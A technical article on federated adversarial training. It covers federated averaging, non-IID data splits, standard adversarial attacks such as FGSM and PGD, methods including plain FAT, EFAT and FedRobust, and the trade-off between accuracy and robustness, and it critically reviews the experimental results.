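# Federated adversarial training

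## Federated learning, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Federated adversarial training trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, and aims to make the model withstand inputs deliberately altered to mislead it. It combines two older techniques. Federated learning trains a shared model while the data stay where they were collected, such as on phones or in hospitals. Adversarial training adds altered inputs that would fool the model to its training, so that it learns to resist them. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) believed that their paper, *FAT*, was the first to study the combination. Most of the experiments use small image datasets, especially MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 small colour photographs (50,000 of them for training) in ten classes such as cats and ships.

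### A round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, or FedAvg, the standard method for federated learning. A central server coordinates the data owners, called clients. Training proceeds in rounds of four steps.

1. The server picks a random fraction $C$ of the clients and sends them the current parameters of the model, $w_t$.
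2. Each chosen client $k$ makes $E$ passes over its own $n_k$ examples (these passes are its local epochs). It works through them in small batches $b$, and after each batch it moves the parameters a little way against the gradient of the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
3. The client sends its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, back to the server.
4. The server averages what it has received, giving more weight to clients with more data:

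$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round and $n$ is the number of examples they hold in total. Suppose two clients take part, one with 300 images and one with 100, and a parameter ends at 0.2 on the first client and 0.6 on the second. The server sets it to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the next round starts from that value.

The examples and their labels never leave the client, which exchanges only model parameters with the server. The larger of the two MNIST networks that McMahan and colleagues trained has about 1.66 million parameters.

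Clients make whole passes over their data between averaging steps because communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 1 MB per second or less and treated computation on the device as negligible by comparison. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds. Ordinary training needed 99,000 batch updates to reach the same accuracy, and each update would have required a round of communication in a federated system.

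Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not, in general, produce a useful network. McMahan and colleagues got a bad result when they averaged two MNIST networks that had started from different random parameters. But when the two networks started from the same parameters and then trained on different images, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg depends on this effect, so every client begins the round from the same $w_t$. The shared start helps less as the clients' parameters move further from $w_t$ during local training, and with very many local epochs FedAvg can stall or diverge.

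### When clients hold different data

Federated learning minimises the average loss over all clients' data, $f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$, where $F_k$ is the average loss on client $k$'s own examples. If the data were assigned to clients at random, they would be IID (independent and identically distributed), and each $F_k$ would be an unbiased estimate of $f$. Real clients' data are usually non-IID, meaning that they come from different distributions, and $F_k$ can then be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$.

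*A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) sorts the differences between clients' data into three kinds. Label skew means that clients hold the classes in different proportions. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals that specialise in particular diseases. Feature skew means that the inputs differ, as when cats have different coats in different regions, or when each client's digits were written by different people. Quantity skew means that some clients have far more data than others.

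Both works define feature skew through the overall distribution of inputs, $P(x)$. Under this definition, label skew would nearly always count as feature skew too, because a client with mostly ships has a different $P(x)$ from a client with mostly cats even if ships and cats look the same everywhere. *CalFAT* (2022), a paper on federated adversarial training under label skew, removes the overlap by comparing inputs within each class. For any two clients $i$ and $u$, its definition of label skew requires that $p_i(y) \neq p_u(y)$ for some class $y$, while $p_i(x \mid y) = p_u(x \mid y)$ for every $x$ and $y$. When the second condition fails, the same class looks different from client to client, which is the useful sense of feature skew.

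Li and colleagues compared FedAvg and three of its successors on nine datasets. Label skew reduced accuracy the most, especially when each client held a single class, while feature and quantity skew had little effect on FedAvg's accuracy. The study used only unaltered inputs for training, so the ranking may not carry over to adversarial training. Researchers have nonetheless concentrated on label skew, and the survey *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that they may overlook the other kinds as a result.

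Real federated datasets are hard to obtain, and their skew is fixed. Most experimenters therefore split a public dataset artificially, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that these splits may not resemble real ones. Three ways of producing label skew are common.

McMahan and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST training images among 100 clients in a way they called pathological. They sorted the images by digit, cut the sorted set into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave each client two shards. A typical client might hold only 300 threes and 300 eights.

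Dirichlet sampling draws random proportions that add up to one, and a concentration parameter $\alpha > 0$ controls how uneven they tend to be. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) draws a separate class mix for each of 100 clients, which hold 500 CIFAR-10 images each. A client whose draw is 70% dogs, 20% cats and 10% ships would get 350 dog, 100 cat and 50 ship images. All clients approach the same mix as $\alpha$ grows, and each ends up with one class as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues instead draw the proportions in which each class is divided among the clients, so three clients might receive 3,000, 1,500 and 500 of the 5,000 cats. Clients then also hold different total numbers of images, which adds some quantity skew to the label skew.

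The same $\alpha$ can mean different amounts of skew in different papers because their formulas differ. Hsu and colleagues (2019) multiply $\alpha$ by a class distribution that sums to one, so with ten equally common classes each class gets a parameter of $\alpha/10$. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full $\alpha$ and uses $\alpha = 0.5$ for severe skew. With Hsu and colleagues' formula, 0.5 would give a much more lopsided split.

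Work on federated adversarial training often uses a simpler way to split data among clients, the skew parameter $s$ from *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (Shah, Dube and colleagues, 2021). The paper divides the classes equally among $K$ clients as "majority" classes. Each client receives $(100 - (K-1)s)$% of the images in each of its majority classes and $s$% of the images in every other class. With CIFAR-10, five clients and $s = 2$, each client has two majority classes. It gets 92% of each (4,600 images) and 2% of each of the other eight classes (100 images), for a total of 10,000 images. Despite its name, a smaller $s$ means more skew, and at $s = 20$ the five-client split is even.

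### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, misclassify a photograph by shifting its pixel values by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can record.

A change usually counts as slight if its L-infinity norm, the size of its largest single entry, is at most a limit $\varepsilon$. The condition $\|\tilde{x} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ allows every pixel value to change at once, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, Zizzo and colleagues allowed 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. The MNIST limit is much larger, but people can still read the digits after changes of about that size because the images are almost pure black and white.

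Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 the sum shifts by about $96m$, although a person would not notice the change in the image. Random noise of the same size changes the sum very little, because its contributions mostly cancel.

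The same reasoning yields a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the correct label:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ this was enough to make one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

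FGSM takes a single stride to the edge of the permitted region and trusts that the loss rises steadily all the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \gamma\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\gamma$, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which moves any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit. Zizzo and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. If the attack starts from the original image, a pixel value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit of 8/255 after four steps, and the projection keeps it there unless a later gradient moves it back. Attackers often start from a random point within the limit instead, and may repeat the attack from several such points.

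### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the permitted change $\delta$ to a given image that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer finds parameters that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice the trainer alternates between the two. For each batch, PGD builds altered images against the current model, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on those images. The attack has to run again for every batch because the model keeps changing. Ten PGD steps add ten gradient computations to the one that updates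 the parameters, making roughly eleven times the work, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that a client's computation is negligible.

If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no permitted change could fool the model. PGD finds only local maxima, so it cannot provide this guarantee, and the evidence for the method is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Under their strongest attacks, their best networks were 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also required larger networks than ordinary classification does, and it usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

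Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that needed less computation, using FGSM and giving the original and altered images equal weight in the loss. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is a large gain, but only against the attack used in training, and one-step training has known weaknesses against stronger attacks.

### The standard test attacks

A model that resists one attack may not resist another, so researchers usually report robust accuracy under several. FGSM, which takes a single step, is the weakest of the common attacks. PGD-20 is PGD with twenty steps. CW, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), uses gradient descent on its own objective to find a small change that causes a misclassification. AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of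 diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines two versions of PGD that need no tuning with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, tested the basic form of federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with label skew. Accuracy was 58.1% on unaltered images, 40.1% under FGSM, 32.6% under PGD-20, 30.9% under CW and 29.2% under AutoAttack. Compared with AutoAttack, testing with FGSM alone would overestimate the model's robustness by more than a third, and testing with PGD-20 alone would overestimate it by about three percentage points.

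### Three attackers, and another meaning of "adversarial"

Writers on federated learning use "attack" and "robust" for three different opponents. Adversarial training is meant to stop only one of them, the evader, who leaves training alone and alters the inputs to the finished model. The evader may well be a client, since the server sends clients the full model and they can compute any gradients they like. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies a related danger, that an adversarial example made against one client's model also fools another's.

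Some attackers disrupt training by tampering with the data or sending the server harmful updates. A client that does this is called a Byzantine client. Other attackers try to recover private data from the updates without interfering with training. In some simple text models, the updates reveal exactly which words a user has typed.

Surveys use "robustness" in different senses. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), it means resistance to saboteurs. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also use it for resistance to information theft. A paper on "robust federated learning" may therefore not cover adversarial examples.

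"Adversarial training" is ambiguous too. *Adversarial Versus Federated* (2025) uses the phrase for a method of segmenting medical images when each client may have only one type of scan. The method addresses non-IID data through a contest during training that pushes the clients' internal representations of their images towards a common form, an idea borrowed from work on moving models between domains. It sets no limit $\varepsilon$ and is not designed to make the model resist tampered scans.

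## How clients train on adversarial examples together

Federated averaging (FedAvg) alone does not protect a model against adversarial examples. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) used FedAvg to train a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 85.8% accurate on unaltered images. A 40-step PGD attack reduced its accuracy to zero, as it did for a centrally trained classifier.

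In the simplest approach, each client runs PGD adversarial training on its own data instead of ordinary training, and the server's averaging stays the same. This baseline is plain FAT, also called FedAvgAT, FedPGD or PGD-AT with FedAvg.

### The federated objective

Adversarial training divides cleanly among clients because the attacker alters each image separately. Client $k$, with $n_k$ images, has the adversarial loss

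$$F_k^{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

and the clients together look for the parameters that minimise the weighted sum:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k^{\text{adv}}(\theta)$$

Zhu and colleagues show that the weighted sum exactly equals the adversarial loss on the pooled data, which ordinary adversarial training would minimize. This holds because the worst change to an image depends only on that image and on $\theta$, not on who holds the image or what else is in the dataset.

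So splitting the data does not change the goal. But the equality holds only if every client evaluates its loss at the same $\theta$, and the clients' parameters differ during local training.

### One round of plain FAT

Shah and colleagues set out the procedure for a system in which every client takes part in every round.

1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta^t$ to the clients.
2. Each client takes a batch of its images and runs PGD on them against its own copy of the model.
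3. The client updates its copy with a training step on the altered images, then returns to step 2 with the next batch. It stops after $E$ passes over its data.
4. The client sends its parameters to the server, which averages them as in FedAvg.

The altered images stay on the client with the originals. All clients attack the same model for the first batch of a round, and then each attacks its own locally updated copy.

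For example, suppose a classifier multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the products, and a higher total means more confidence in label 1. The input is $x = (0.3, 0.2)$ with label 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the best attack moves each value by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the total. A client with weights $(2, -1)$ changes the input to $(0.2, 0.3)$, which lowers its total from 0.4 to 0.1. A client with weights $(1, 1)$ changes it to $(0.2, 0.1)$, which lowers its total from 0.5 to 0.3. If the two clients hold equal amounts of data, the server averages their weights to $(1.5, 0)$, but neither client made its example against those weights.

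An example made against one model may be useless against another. The first client's example has a total of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 in the second client's model, the same as the unaltered input. Both clients' examples are as damaging as possible to the averaged model, but only because that model gives the second value a weight of zero. If the second client's weights had been $(1, 3)$, it would still have produced the same example as before, but the average would have been $(1.5, 1)$. In that model, the worst permitted input has a total of 0.4, while the first client's example has a total of 0.6, barely below the unaltered input's 0.65. Training on that example would therefore have taught the first client little about the averaged model's weakness.

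Shah and colleagues argue that more local training tunes each client's adversarial examples more closely to its own data and model, which adds to client drift.

Averaging might therefore have destroyed the robustness the clients had learned. Shah and colleagues checked this by repeating McMahan and colleagues' averaging experiment with adversarial training. Two clients started from the same parameters and trained on separate random parts of CIFAR-10. The averaged model had a much lower loss on the whole training set than either client's model, on both unaltered and adversarial images. With five clients, one local epoch per round and IID data, plain FAT had nearly the same robust accuracy as central adversarial training, with both at 42% on one network and 44% on another.

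### The first experiments

Zizzo and colleagues had already compared federated with central adversarial training in 2020. Their clients trained on batches that mixed altered and unaltered images. For a batch of $N$ images, of which the client alters the first $M$, the gradient is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i) + \sum_{i=M+1}^{N} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

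The mixing ratio $M/N$ is the share of adversarial examples. A ratio of 1 gives the form of adversarial training Shah and colleagues used, and a ratio of 0 gives ordinary training. Some later methods set the balance with weights in the loss instead. For example, Xiong and colleagues multiply the loss on unaltered images by $\alpha$ and the loss on PGD images by $1 - \alpha$.

The first experiments used 51 clients and a mixing ratio of 0.5. Each client had an equal share of the data and took part in every round. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

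| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Robust accuracy, central | Robust accuracy, federated | Clean accuracy, central | Clean accuracy, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 92.76% | 90.92% | 99.15% | 99.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 80.35% | 69.41% | 89.33% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 38.58% | 35.59% | 75.20% | 70.29% |

The federated models came close to the central ones, except on Fashion-MNIST, where they lost eleven points of robustness. Zizzo and colleagues called the setting idealised, and it was especially easy because the clients sent their parameters to the server after every batch of 64 images, as in the paper's experiments on Byzantine clients. The clients' models had no time to move apart, so each client always attacked a model very close to the shared one. This also required a round of communication for every batch, which FedAvg is designed to avoid. Shah and colleagues'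 result with IID data is better evidence that plain FAT can work, because each of their clients processed about 10,000 images between averages.

For a more realistic test, Zizzo and colleagues used FE-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters from 62 classes, divided among 3,500 users. The data are non-IID because each user holds a separate set of images. Three users took part in each round, and each made one pass over its images in batches of ten. Training ran for 2,500 rounds, so each user took part about twice on average. PGD used up to 40 steps of size 0.01, with a perturbation limit of 0.3.

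Training was unstable and failed to converge when the mixing ratio, the share of each batch that is adversarial, was 0.5 or 1. It worked only when the clients began with few adversarial examples. The best run used a ratio of 0.1 for the first 200 rounds, or one adversarial image in each batch of ten, and 0.8 for the remaining 2,300.

| Training on FE-MNIST | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
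| FedAvg, no adversarial training | 0.0% | 82.61% |
| Plain FAT, ratio 0.1, then 0.5 | 27.68% | 74.81% |
| Plain FAT, ratio 0.1, then 0.8 | 33.69% | 72.28% |
| Central adversarial training | 37.21% | 82.11% |

Central adversarial training on FE-MNIST also failed at ratios of 0.5 and 1 and needed to start at 0.1, so the federated setting may not be the cause of the failures. The loss of clean accuracy looks more specific to the federated model, which lost about ten points compared with FedAvg, while the central model lost almost nothing. This comparison is imperfect because the central run used Adam as its optimiser instead of plain gradient descent.

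The schedule is hard to transfer. Waiting until round 400 to raise the ratio slowed convergence considerably, and so did larger batches. Zizzo and colleagues found good settings by trying many, but they point out that a real federation may not allow such a search because nobody has access to all the data. The gains were also uneven, as clients with lower clean accuracy tended to have lower robust accuracy too.

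The robust accuracy figures for FE-MNIST are also too high. When Zizzo and colleagues tested the models with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, robust accuracy fell by a further 10–20%. They had expected a smaller drop and could not explain the difference. If the 10–20% is in percentage points, the best federated model was about 14–24% accurate under the stronger attack.

Some much higher figures reported for plain FAT are unreliable. *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2023) reported 77% accuracy under PGD for ten clients with IID CIFAR-10 data, but the same model was only 66% accurate on unaltered images, and an attack should lower accuracy, not raise it. The likely cause is the random noise that Dang and colleagues added to the test images, which they expected to distort the changes computed by the attacker.

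Zhang and colleagues provide a more credible baseline, averaging robust accuracy over FGSM, PGD, CW and another iterative attack. On CIFAR-10, plain FAT reached 58.0% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy with IID data, and 46.8% and 26.8% with non-IID data.

### Examples from other clients' models

In most later work, each client still attacks its own model. *Lorica* (2025) defines a client's adversarial examples as those that maximise the loss of that client's model. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain–computer interfaces, also generates them against each client's own model, but uses one-step FGSM instead of PGD to save computation.

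Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data*, objected that a client trained this way sees only the weaknesses of its own model, and that examples made against other models may still fool it. Their method, EFAT, gives each client examples made by the others. Clients cannot simply exchange altered versions of their private images, because an image changed by at most $\varepsilon$ still shows its content. EFAT therefore relies on a labelled public dataset:

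1. The server trains an initial model on the public data. It sends every client this model and a random portion of the public images (5% or 10% in the experiments).
2. Each client runs PGD on its public images against its own model and sends the altered images to the other clients.
3. Each client trains on its private images, unaltered, together with the altered public images that it made and those that it received.
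4. The server averages the models with FedAvg.

In the experiments, the clients trained locally for five rounds between exchanges. Luo and colleagues compared EFAT with local PGD and with two simpler versions of EFAT, which show where the improvement comes from. One version trains on the shared public images unaltered. The other alters a client's own public images but not those from other clients. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 when each client received 10% of the public data. The concentration parameter of the Dirichlet split is 100 for nearly identical clients and 0.01 for extreme label skew.

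| Training | Clean, 100 | PGD-20, 100 | Clean, 0.01 | PGD-20, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local PGD on private images | 72.91% | 61.79% | 72.93% | 59.80% |
| All public images unaltered | 82.32% | 43.49% | 82.89% | 42.20% |
| Only own public images altered | 81.45% | 62.45% | 81.57% | 62.12% |
| EFAT | 73.39% | 68.35% | 75.57% | 68.43% |

Under extreme skew, EFAT beat local PGD by almost nine points in robust accuracy and nearly three in clean accuracy. The last two rows isolate the effect of other clients' attacks. Altering the images from other clients raised robust accuracy from 62.1% to 68.4% but reduced clean accuracy by six points. With only 5% of the public data per client, robust accuracy rose much more, from 49.4% to 67.5%.

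These figures are weaker evidence about non-IID data than the method's name suggests. Local PGD had a clean accuracy of 72.9% both with nearly identical clients and with extreme skew, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw plain FAT lose eleven points. Something in the set-up, perhaps the initial training on public data, seems to have removed most of the difficulty that EFAT was supposed to overcome.

The second test used Digit-Five, which combines five collections of digits in different styles, such as handwriting and house numbers. Four clients held one collection each, and a model trained on the fifth produced the adversarial examples. When the fifth collection was Synthetic Digits, accuracy was 61.8% with local PGD and 85.8% with EFAT. Sharing unaltered public images alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from more varied digits rather than from other clients'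 attacks. For two of the five collections, MNIST-M and SVHN, a simpler version did better than EFAT.

All of these attacks were black-box, meaning that the attacker built the examples on a separate model and never saw the one under attack. Luo and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers do not normally know a model's parameters. But a client does know them, so the EFAT results don't show how well the method would withstand an attack by a client.

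The server can also supply the perturbed examples. In *Adversarial Robustness through Bias Variance Decomposition* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the server sends clients a small number of examples designed to increase both the average error of their models and the disagreement between them. In *TrajSyn* (2025), the clients do no adversarial training. The server uses the sequence of model updates to build a synthetic dataset that resembles the clients' data, runs adversarial training on it and sends out the resulting model.

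### One distortion for a whole client

PGD computes a new change for every image in every batch. Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, replaced these with a single distortion per client. Their starting point was feature skew. Photographs from one phone share the quirks of its camera, such as its brightness and contrast, and another phone has different quirks. They modelled this as an affine transformation, which sends every image $x$ on client $k$ to

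$$\Lambda^k x + \delta^k$$

The matrix $\Lambda^k$ rescales and mixes the pixel values, and the vector $\delta^k$ adds a fixed pattern. For instance, if $\Lambda^k$ is 0.9 times the identity matrix $I$ and every entry of $\delta^k$ is 0.05, the client's images lose some contrast and gain a constant amount of brightness.

Training prepares the model for the worst such distortion on each client. With $K$ clients that hold $m$ images each, the objective is

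$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\; \max_{\Lambda^k,\, \delta^k} \Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\theta, \Lambda^k x_j^k + \delta^k, y_j^k) - \lambda\|\Lambda^k - I\|_F^2 - \lambda\|\delta^k\|_2^2\Big]$$

The two penalties replace a strict limit $\varepsilon$. They grow as the transformation moves further from the identity, which leaves the image unchanged, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps it closer to the identity.

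In FedRobust, each client keeps its current $\Lambda^k$ and $\delta^k$ and updates them instead of solving the inner problem from scratch. At every local step, it adjusts them slightly to raise the loss and adjusts its copy of the model slightly to lower it. After a fixed number of steps, the client sends the model to the server for averaging but keeps the distortion locally. The distortion improves over the course of training, and the client avoids the ten or so PGD steps per batch. However, storing the distortion takes memory. For CIFAR-10 images, a full matrix $\Lambda^k$ has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million, nearly as many as the parameters in a typical small image classifier.

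Reisizadeh and colleagues tested FedRobust on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, each with 5,000 images and its own slight random distortion. At test time, they searched for the affine distortion that hurt the model most. On CIFAR-10, FedRobust outperformed FedAvg by as much as 54%, and it outperformed federated training with one-step or ten-step attacks in most of the experiments. It trained four times as fast as the ten-step version. The paper also proves that FedRobust converges under certain conditions on the loss.

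More surprisingly, FedRobust almost always matched federated PGD training against PGD attacks. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that affine distortions can cover the changes that such attacks cause. This is a strong conclusion to draw from the evidence, because an affine distortion applies one rule to all of a client's images, while PGD tailors its change to each image and label. The attacks in this test also limited the overall size of the change (its L2 norm) rather than the change to each pixel, so the results cannot be compared with robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. The experiments did not include AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year.

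### A shared or a personal attacker

In both plain FAT and FedRobust, the server averages the models, while the attacks stay on the clients. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (Yashwanth, Bulusu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the right division in general. Earlier theoretical work on federated min-max problems had the server average the variables of the inner maximisation too. That makes little sense for adversarial training, because the change to one client's image has no counterpart on another client, which may not even have the same number of images.

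Averaging becomes possible when the attacker is a small neural network that generates changes, because such a network has the same parameters everywhere. The clients can then share one attacker, $y$, or each keep its own, $y_k$. If $f_k$ is the loss on client $k$, the two choices lead to different objectives:

$$\min_\theta \max_{y} \frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k(\theta, y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \max_{y_k} f_k(\theta, y_k)$$

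For any given model and the same set of permitted attackers, the second maximum is at least as large as the first, because every client could choose the shared attacker. A shared attacker often has to trade damage to one client against damage to another. If one client has mostly cat images and another mostly ships, a change that makes images look less like cats lowers the first client's accuracy and may even raise the second's. Personal attackers are therefore a harder test for the model. "Stackelberg" in the title refers to a game in which a leader (the model) commits to a move and followers (the attackers) respond.

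Yashwanth and colleagues compared the two on Banking-77, a collection of texts that a model sorts by what the writer wants. They kept its 20 most frequent classes and split the texts among ten clients with strong label skew (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1). Words can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the attacker altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the language model BERT uses to represent a text. A two-layer network turned random noise into these alterations. All ten clients took part in each of the 100 training rounds.

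| Training | Accuracy on the worst client | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 34.09% | 55.56% |
| Shared attacker | 34.09% | 55.60% |
| Personal attackers | 38.18% | 54.50% |

Personal attackers raised accuracy on unaltered texts by four points for the worst-served client, but lowered average accuracy by about one point. The experiment did not attack the finished models, so it provides no evidence that personal attackers make a model more resistant to adversarial examples. The attackers were also weak compared with PGD, because their only input was random noise and they could not adapt a change to a particular text.

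A clearer difference appeared in a related problem, where the adversary gives more weight to the groups of examples on which the model does badly, instead of altering inputs. Yashwanth and colleagues coloured MNIST digits so that colour usually predicted the label. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.2% with ordinary training, 52.2% with a shared adversary and 72.4% with personal ones. This supports the argument for keeping adversaries local, though for a different kind of robustness.

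Averaging the clients' models on the server partly cancels the random errors that come from training on small batches. Personal attackers don't get this benefit because they never leave their clients. Yashwanth and colleagues analysed the case in which a small gradient guarantees that an attack is close to the best one (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz, or PL, condition). Their bound for the basic method contains a term proportional to $\sigma^2/\mu^2$ that no choice of step size removes, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the attacker's gradient and $\mu$ measures how strongly the condition holds.

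Their correction has each client save a copy of the model and the attacker, $(\bar\theta, \bar y_k)$, whenever the server averages the models. The client also computes the attacker's gradient at the saved point on all of its data. For each later batch $b$, it replaces the attacker's gradient with

$$\nabla_y f_k(\theta, y_k; b) - \nabla_y f_k(\bar\theta, \bar y_k; b) + \nabla_y f_k(\bar\theta, \bar y_k)$$

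The first two terms use the same batch, so their random errors nearly cancel as long as the current model and attacker are close to the saved ones. The correction requires an additional gradient computation at every step and a pass over all the client's data at every round. On an artificial problem built to satisfy the PL condition, the corrected method reduced the squared gradient of the objective to roughly a hundredth of the level at which the basic method stalled. Real adversarial training may not satisfy this condition, and the Banking-77 experiment did not test whether it does.

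The analysis also assumes that every client takes part in every round. A client that misses several rounds returns with an attacker fitted to an old model, and Yashwanth and colleagues do not resolve that case. Plain FAT avoids the problem because it restarts PGD on each batch and keeps no attacker between rounds.

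## The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training usually raises a model's accuracy under attack but lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs, known as clean accuracy. The size of this loss is often hard to see because researchers tend to report both accuracies of the robust model without the clean accuracy that ordinary training would have given. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplied this missing figure for nearly all of 186 centrally trained robust models. With $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the robust models averaged 87.5% on unaltered images and 53.4% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy was, on average, 7.6 points lower than that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

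Federated adversarial training also pays for non-IID data, and a low clean accuracy may come from either cause.

### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of $d + 1$ numbers. The first number, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ numbers comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small.

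Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$. A single weak number is almost useless for predicting the label, because its mean is only 0.03 from zero and its standard deviation is 1. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for $x_1$.

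Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$. Moving each weak number by 0.06 towards the wrong label reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses the average from 99.9% to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because $x_1$ is always 1 or −1 and a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

A cleverer combination of the numbers cannot escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

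$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

which is $19\delta$ in this example. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and with 96% it is at most 76%.

The limit exists because some attacked inputs look exactly like unaltered inputs with the opposite label. When an input with label +1 and $x_1 = 1$ is attacked, its weak numbers look like those of label −1. An unaltered input with label −1 looks the same when its $x_1$ is also 1. The classifier has to treat the two alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Inputs whose $x_1$ matches their label make up 95% of attacked inputs, but their unaltered lookalikes make up only 5% of unaltered inputs. Each point of clean accuracy that the classifier gives up can therefore raise robust accuracy by at most 19 points.

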